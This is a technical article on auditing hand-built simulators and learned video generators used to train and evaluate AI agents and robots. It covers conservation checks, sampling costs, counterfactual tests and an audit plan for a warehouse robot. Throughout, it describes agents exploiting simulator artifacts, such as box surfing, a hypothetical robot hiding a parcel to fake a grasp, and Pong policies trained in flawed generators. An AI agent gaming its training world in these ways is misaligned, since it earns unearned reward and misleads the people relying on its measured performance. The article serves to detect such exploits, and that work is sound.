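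A supervisor like this can catch faults that are visible, last long enough to detect and matter to the plan. If a robot is supposed to move a checkers piece and the piece vanishes, Gemini can detect that the step has failed and send a new caption. It is much less likely to detect a piece that slides slightly too far, and it cannot establish from one rollout that pieces slip too rarely. It would miss any pattern too faint to survive the processing of its input images.

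The supervisor and the generator may also be wrong in the same way. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini Omni, another member of the Gemini family, anchors Genie 4's worlds in real appearance and behaviour. If the models learned from similar videos, they may accept the same mistakes about how liquids pour or cloth folds. If 5% of steps contain a fault and the supervisor overlooks one fault in ten, then 0.5% of steps contain a fault that gets through. If it overlooks six in ten of the faults that this generator tends to make, the figure is 3%. Google DeepMind does not report how many faults Gemini catches. The detector that Chen and colleagues built for robot training learned from comparisons with real video, while Gemini appears to judge the generated video without such comparisons.

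Steering creates a further problem if developers train agents in the scene. Gemini is meant to keep events moving coherently towards a goal. If an agent fumbles a piece and the next caption describes the piece reaching its square, the agent may get credit for a move it did not make. Developers could avoid this by letting the supervisor report faults without correcting them, and discarding the affected rollouts.

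Supervision also makes a rollout harder to replay. NDTV quotes Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini steers the scene between the user's inputs, so a log of those inputs is incomplete. An auditor would also need Gemini's messages and their timing, and would have to check whether an update to Gemini had changed the world while Genie's weights stayed the same.

Google DeepMind, quoted in The Indian Express, sees promise in hybrids that combine code and language models with generated images. Written code could help with checkers, because the rules fit into a short program that would reject every illegal move, provided another model read the board correctly from the picture. Pouring a liquid can't be described by an equally short set of rules.

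The table compares the designs on the four contrasts.

| Design | Can an auditor trace the cause? | Does a run repeat? | Does the prompt affect artifacts? | Can developers repair it without retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by a language model | Yes, but there may be millions of lines | The program can, but a language-model judge may not | Only while the model writes the code | Yes, line by line |
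| Environment simulated in text | Not to a rule, though some errors are easy to establish | Only with the seed, settings and server load fixed | Strongly | Partly, by changing the instructions |
| Written vehicle, generated images | For the car's motion | The motion can, and the images can if the noise is saved | No text prompt, but the recorded frames matter | For the vehicle only |
| Generator with a supervising model | No | Only if the supervisor's messages are saved too | Yes, including the supervisor's captions | Partly, by changing the supervisor |

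## How to audit each kind of world

A world that combines written code with generated images needs two audits, because an auditor can test a written rule directly but has to judge a generator mostly by its output. Both audits start from a description of the intended world. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) advises testing a game's collisions and friction against the game's own rules and tolerances, since the designers may not have wanted realistic physics.

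### Tests for a hand-built simulator

Code review means going through the constants, reward terms and limits one at a time, comparing values that should match and asking what happens outside the expected range. It can show that a rule holds in every state that reaches a given line of code, which no number of test runs can do. It works less well when several rules that are harmless on their own combine to cause a fault, as they did in box surfing.

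Conservation checks can catch some of these combinations without anybody foreseeing them. The total momentum of a group of bodies changes only through forces from outside the group:

Δ(Σ mᵢvᵢ) = F_outside · Δt.

An agent in mid-air has nothing to push against, so its sideways momentum should stay constant even if it tries to move. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena, that momentum would have grown at every step, because the program applied the movement force even when the agent had no foothold. An auditor could have found this rule by checking momentum before the first game, without anticipating how agents would exploit it with boxes. Simulators only approximate physics, so small violations are normal. Halving the time step helps distinguish approximation errors from a wrong rule, since approximation errors should shrink while a wrong rule keeps adding the same momentum per second.

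Symmetry checks work in a similar way. Let M swap the left and right legs of the MuJoCo walker, in both the state and the action. A walker with equal legs should satisfy

f(Ms, Ma) = M f(s, a).

The walker whose feet have unequal friction fails this test as soon as a foot slips, but a walker with the same wrong friction on both feet passes.

Regression tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to store, and they need repeatable runs. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tested repeatability in a hand-built video game by saving games in progress, restoring them and comparing how they continued. The continuations matched in all 99 tests. A simulator that failed 3% of the time would pass 99 tests in a row about once in 20 tries, so the result does not rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%.

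A program can run these checks, so testing a million random states takes little more than computer time. But a person still has to specify each property to check. Checks for momentum and symmetry would not have caught the missing edge of the hide-and-seek field, because it violated neither.

### Tests for a learned generator

An audit of a generator applies to one checkpoint. The auditor freezes that checkpoint and logs each rollout's prompt, seed, starting frames, actions and any other settings needed to replay it, so that a colleague can examine exactly the same rollout.

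An auditor can then sample rollouts to estimate how often visible artifacts occur. The three warning signals Hansen and Wang derived can put the most doubtful rollouts first, but they may miss a mistake the generator makes every time.

To find out whether the generator responds to the agent, the auditor starts twice from the same history and changes only the actions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, compare the effect of the change in the two worlds:

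Δ = d(Φ(τᵃ), Φ(τᵇ)) and Δ̂ = d(Φ(τ̂ᵃ), Φ(τ̂ᵇ)).

Here τᵃ and τᵇ are the real rollouts from actions a and b, and hats mark the generated ones. Φ extracts the features that matter for the task, such as the parcel's position, and d measures distance. If Δ is large and Δ̂ is close to zero, the action has too little effect in the generator. Old recordings often can't provide both real rollouts, because they may contain only the usual action. Someone then has to reset the scene and carry out the alternative.

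*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes such a test for robot generators that show success too readily. The researchers replayed the actions of successful demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, up to a certain point, then altered them so that the task failed. The released generator's predicted values for successful and failed runs differed by only 0.002. Training on 140 of these altered runs widened the gap to 0.124, while training on 140 ordinary failures by a policy widened it only to 0.014. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the beginnings that the altered runs shared with successful ones may not fully explain the larger gap.

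Even simple movement commands are worth testing. In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), Genie 3 scored 76 out of 100 for following commands in first-person worlds, while several lesser-known generators scored above 90.

Kieto built a more detailed tool for a generator of a team battle game with ten heroes, computer-controlled troops and defensive towers. The generator has only 660,000 weights and predicts positions, health and other numbers instead of pictures. The tool starts the game and the generator from the same state, feeds both the same actions and compares every unit at every step. Over one 300-step stretch, the generated heroes used abilities 269 times, compared with 95 times in the real game.

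Over many such comparisons, the generator reproduced only 17% of the stuns, which briefly disable an enemy, and its heroes died too rarely, by a factor of 2.4. The policy trained in it won 70% of its matches in the real game when playing from one side of the map, mostly by pushing towards towers, and made little use of stuns. Such comparisons can therefore suggest which skills an agent will fail to learn. They require an intended world that can be saved and restarted, so they can't be used for most physical settings, such as kitchens.

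### What sampling costs

If an artifact occurs in a fraction p of independent rollouts, the chance that n rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

With p = 1/1,000, that is 2,995 rollouts, or about 100 hours of video at two minutes per rollout. If reviewers notice the artifact in only half of the rollouts that contain it, p/2 replaces p in the formula and the number rises to 5,990.

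Prompts multiply the work because an artifact may occur in one family of prompts, such as kitchens at night or warehouses with glass shelves, and nowhere else. If the developers use 200 families, auditing each one separately takes 200 × 2,995 = 599,000 rollouts, even when reviewers overlook nothing. One person would need about ten working years to watch them. If the artifact did occur in every family at this rate, the auditor should still expect to miss it in about ten of them.

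Training runs are larger still. Over ten million episodes, an artifact that appears in 1 of every 1,000 would appear about 10,000 times, so a sample of 2,995 rollouts could be clean even if the agent would meet the artifact thousands of times in training. Ruling out even a rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million rollouts, three times as many as the training run.

Warning signals can reduce the number of rollouts that people need to watch. Suppose a signal flags 5% of rollouts, including 60% of those with the artifact. The artifact then occurs in 1.2% of flagged rollouts, and reviewers need to watch 249 of them instead of 2,995 rollouts without the signal. Producing those 249 still requires generating about 5,000 rollouts. The flagged rollouts would not include an artifact that never triggers the signal, so reviewers should also watch some rollouts chosen at random.

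### A trained agent goes elsewhere

These numbers hold only if the auditor samples the kind of rollouts the agent will later see, because the rate p depends on the policy, and training changes the policy. Suppose an exploit needs a specific sequence of ten button presses, with six buttons to choose from. A player pressing buttons at random produces the sequence about once in 60 million attempts, so an audit with random actions will almost certainly miss it. An agent that earns a little reward for each correct press can learn the whole sequence and use it in every episode.

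Kieto measured this shift. On recordings like its training data, the generator predicted about the right number of tower falls. On 100 new games played by the trained policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as happened, and after 200 steps its estimates of health were worse than assuming no change. Bringing down towers earned reward, so overpredicting tower falls made the policy look better than it was. Further training on the policy's own games brought the predicted number to within 16% of the real one.

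An auditor should therefore take samples throughout training, using the policy as it is at each stage.

### Generators tested against reality

When somebody can run the intended world, comparing its results with those from the generated world can show how far to trust the generated one. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team made this comparison in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025). The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to predict all four camera views of a two-armed robot from the current images and a series of planned robot poses. Eight versions of a policy attempted five tasks in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. Each generated episode lasted 8 seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. Across the study, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

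The generator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were too low, but they rose roughly in proportion to the real rates. The team then tested its best policy in scenes with an added coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. Predicted and real success in these scenes had a linear correlation of 0.86. The generator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success the most.

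The team also used the generator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were still on it, and it did the same when the team recreated the scene with real props.

The generated video contained errors despite the good correlations. In one published example, an object appears from nothing while the gripper is handling a different one. The team lists contact with small objects and keeping scenes consistent for a minute or longer among the remaining challenges. Short episodes also hide errors that take time to develop. If each frame had a 0.1% chance of a break, a two-minute rollout would have a 94% chance of breaking, compared with only 17% for an 8-second clip.

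Newer generators have come closer to real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a public ranking of eight policies on real robots, and the agreement improved with more trials. But such a figure applies only to the generator tested. *BWM* (2026) reports that when the same five policies were run in six generators, the correlations with a hand-built simulator ranged from 0.483 to 0.986.

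A high correlation can also hide errors that would mislead someone choosing the best policy. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison generator reached a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. PrimeSim's own generator ranked all eight correctly. Its scores came from policies that reacted to the generated pictures, which some tests leave out. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its generator received each policy's action sequence from the start. The policies never saw a generated picture, so they could not respond to cues in one.

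A hand-built simulator can predict a real robot's performance worse than a learned generator does, even if an auditor can inspect every line of its code. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared four robot policies on three tasks. Success in its learned generator had an average correlation of 0.942 with real success, compared with 0.411 for a hand-built simulation of the tasks. With four policies, unrelated scores would have a correlation above 0.9 on a single task about one time in 20, but similar results on all three tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

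### Why a good ranking does not rule out an exploit

Such tests support using a generator to compare finished policies, but training policies in it is riskier. Suppose eight policies succeed between 30% and 85% of the time, each at the same rate in the generator as in reality. Training starts from the best one and tries many small changes. One change makes the robot's hand hide the parcel from the camera, and the generator then shows a successful grasp. The resulting policy succeeds 95% of the time in the generator and 20% of the time in reality. The generator still ranks the original eight correctly because none of them hid the parcel.

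*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a geometric condition under which two worlds rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This happens if a small change to some policy raises the expected reward in one world and lowers it in the other. Ranking a few policies does not guarantee safety, because training follows the slope of expected reward from one policy to the next. The paper also gives a counterexample showing that restricting the agent to a finite list of policies is not enough to guarantee safety either.

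Yu and colleagues recommend measuring the gap for the policy that training in the generator actually produces. If π̂ is that policy, the exploitability gap is

ρ̂(π̂) − ρ(π̂),

which is the training world's error e(π̂). For the agents that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in a generated Doom, the gap was 1,893 time steps at the lowest temperature and −174 at the best one. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty works on using generators to train, plan or evaluate policies. About a dozen reported how well a generator ranked fixed policies, and almost none reported this gap.

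Predicted rewards can be close to actual rewards, as they were in *Dream-MPC* (2026) for a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The researchers think this is because their agent looked only a short way ahead and planned again at every step.

### Five generators of Pong

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) separated generators from the agents trained alongside them. They reproduced five well-known agents, each of which learns by alternating between playing the real game, training its generator and practising in it. Then they froze the five generators and trained a new policy from scratch in each. Pong scores run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21.

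| Agent | Original policy in real Pong | New policy from the frozen generator, in real Pong |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from one training run per policy, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drop is large in every case except DreamerV3, which started with a lower score. The researchers repeated the Pong test on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, which needed too much computing time. The new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the agent.

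The video looked consistent when the original policies played in their own generators. When Lu and colleagues had a policy trained in real Pong play in them instead, the ball or the paddle disappeared, the ball reversed direction for no reason, and one generator failed to respond properly to the player's actions. An auditor who watched only the agent's own rollouts would have missed these faults, so there is good reason to sample with outside policies too.

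A policy may score low because the ball kept vanishing while it practised, so a low score does not prove that it exploited anything. Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents did well because fresh recordings kept correcting the generator near the agents' current behaviour. When they froze the generators partway through training, two of the agents clearly got worse but Simulus did not, so these corrections explain only part of the difference.

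They also tried to fix the generators by giving extra weight to errors around the ball, which is so small that it hardly affects the average image error. In a separate test, new policies from four of the five generators improved by 6 to 12 points on average, although all still lost more points than they won. STORM's generator did not improve, probably because its main fault was its poor response to actions. The method requires somebody to know in advance that the ball matters.

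### Searching for high reward

An auditor can also look for exploits by training policies to maximize reward and examining the highest-scoring rollouts. Yu and colleagues propose running a safe selection of these in the real environment. For robot laboratories with little time, they suggest at least checking whether the action sequences with the highest predicted scores succeed on the robot.

This search can prove that an exploit exists, but not that none does. An audit with less computing power than the final training run may stop too early, as the small-batch hide-and-seek runs did before the agents learned box surfing. A search with one random seed may also settle on one exploit and miss others.

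The reward inside the generator doesn't reliably show whether something has gone wrong. In Kieto's experiments, policies that had been winning about 30 of 60 real games fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements in the generated games closely tracked this collapse, including the reward, the number of deaths and the randomness of the policy's choices. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with the wins. The policy was learning to avoid fights because avoiding them looked like a good strategy in the generator. Kieto prevented the collapse by keeping the policy close to the version that had won the most real games.

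### Moving the agent to another world

If no real environment is available, the auditor can run the finished policy in a second generator or a hand-built simulator. An exploit that depends on the first generator's artifacts should stop working there. A sharp fall in reward shows the auditor where to look, but the fault may be in the second world, so someone has to compare the two rollouts and decide which departs from the intended world.

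Equal rewards are harder to interpret because the two worlds may share the artifact. Suppose each generator shows 10% of failed grasps as successes. Both will be wrong on 1% of failed grasps if their errors are independent, but may both be wrong on nearly 10% if the errors come from the same gap in shared training recordings. Training one network twice with different seeds removes little of this overlap. Even generators from different laboratories can be related. For example, *WorldEval* uses the video model Wan 2.1, and the comparison generator in *PrimeSim* uses its successor, Wan 2.2.

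A hand-built simulator has less in common with a generator, but the two can still share errors. If the simulator's programmers took the friction of cardboard from the recordings that trained the generator, a mistake in those recordings affects both. Two simulators that use the same physics engine can share its contact errors. If the same network computes the reward in both worlds, changing the world does not help expose a policy that has learned to fool that network.

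### Removing the suspected cue

Testing a suspected cue takes far fewer rollouts than finding an unsuspected artifact, which can take thousands. For the agent that reaches for the brighter parcel, about 40 rollouts are enough if half of them lack the difference in brightness.

In a hand-built simulator, the auditor edits the rendering code and reruns the same seeds. In a learned generator, editing a frame also changes the history used to generate later frames. The auditor can avoid this by editing only the copy of the frame that the policy receives.

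A fall in success may only mean that the edited picture confused the policy by looking unusual. An equally strong edit to an irrelevant part of the picture, such as the floor, serves as a control. Success may also stay the same even though the agent uses the cue. If the target is both brighter and sharper, for example, the agent may switch from one cue to the other when only one is removed. If the auditor permanently hides a real cue from the agent, as comma.ai did with its driving network, the other cues need testing again.

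An auditor who knows that two worlds differ in many places may want to know which differences matter. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) replay a failed rollout while switching selected time steps from one world's rules to the other's. If the score recovers, the cause lies among the switched steps. They measure each step's contribution by its Shapley value, which is its average effect over many combinations of switched steps. To save time, they test long blocks of steps first, discard those without an effect and keep dividing the rest.

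In one test, a trained policy scored 21 in normal Pong and 15 when the screen went black at random moments. Only two blackouts mattered, and one made the agent lose a point more than 50 steps later. A reviewer comparing the pictures would have flagged every blackout equally. For rollouts of up to 3,000 steps, the method found the decisive blackouts with at most 156 replays. Without the division into blocks, the same calculation failed on the longest rollouts even with 5,000 replays.

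Li and colleagues planted these errors in hand-built games, where they could restore any state and switch the rules at will. They leave learned generators to future work. With a generator of real kitchens, an auditor would have to rebuild the scene by hand to switch to the real world mid-rollout. The method also assumes that only a few steps matter and that their effects do not cancel out.

### An audit plan for one generator

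Suppose a company wants to use a learned generator to train a warehouse robot to fetch named parcels. Rollouts last 30 seconds, the prompts fall into 200 families, and the company plans ten million training episodes. It has a fenced test area with a real robot, shelves and parcels. Before any tests, the auditor writes down which results would stop the project, so that nobody can adjust those criteria afterwards.

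1. **Freeze and replay.** The auditor saves the checkpoint and the code that runs it, fixes the batch size and logs everything needed for replay. Then the auditor replays 100 rollouts chosen at random. If all of them match, the share that would not is probably below 3%.
2. **Watch and measure.** Reviewers watch 30 random rollouts from each family and the 20 with the strongest warning signals, 10,000 in all, which takes about 83 hours. A program checks 2,995 rollouts per family for faults it can measure, such as a change in the number of parcels or a gripper that closes without a command.
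3. **Change the actions.** The robot repeats 200 recorded situations in the test area, once with the usual action and once with an alternative, such as keeping the gripper open. The auditor compares the outcomes with the generated ones and includes plenty of near misses.
4. **Search for exploits.** The company trains several policies with different seeds, at least one of them for the full ten million episodes. The robot then tries the best policy 100 times. If the generator predicts 90 successes and the robot achieves 60, the gap is far larger than the sampling error of about 10 points.
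5. **Look for the cause.** The auditor runs the same policies in a hand-built copy of the test area and in a generator trained on other recordings. Reviewers examine the rollouts on which the worlds disagree, and the auditor removes each suspected cue in turn.

Reviewers of the 6,000 random rollouts in step 2 have a 95% chance of noticing an artifact that occurs in 1 of 1,000 rollouts across all families, even if they overlook half of the cases. An artifact confined to one family would have to occur in about 19% of that family's rollouts for them to have the same chance. The program can find rarer artifacts, but only of the kinds it was built to measure. Its 599,000 rollouts require generating nearly 5,000 hours of video.

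If the generator passes, the company can start using it for training. After every 500,000 episodes, reviewers watch new rollouts from the current policy, and the robot makes 50 attempts in the test area. Over the whole training run, that adds up to 1,000 real attempts. Some changes call for a new audit, or part of one:

| Change | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| Any retraining of the generator | The whole audit, starting with prompts, frames and actions that once produced an artifact |
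| New software, GPU type, precision or batch size | The replay test, and the other steps if the frames differ |
| A new prompt family or camera position | Steps 2 and 3 for the new material |
| A new reward network | The search for exploits |
| A larger policy, new sensors or longer training | The search for exploits and the cue tests |
| Stronger warning signals than in the audit | Step 2, with the current policy |
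| Success rising on screen but not in the test area | Steps 3 to 5, while training pauses |

A failure after deployment should also reopen the audit. The auditor recreates the starting scene in the generator and replays the robot's actions. If the real robot dropped a parcel but the generated one doesn't, the auditor keeps the recording of the failure as a test for every later checkpoint.
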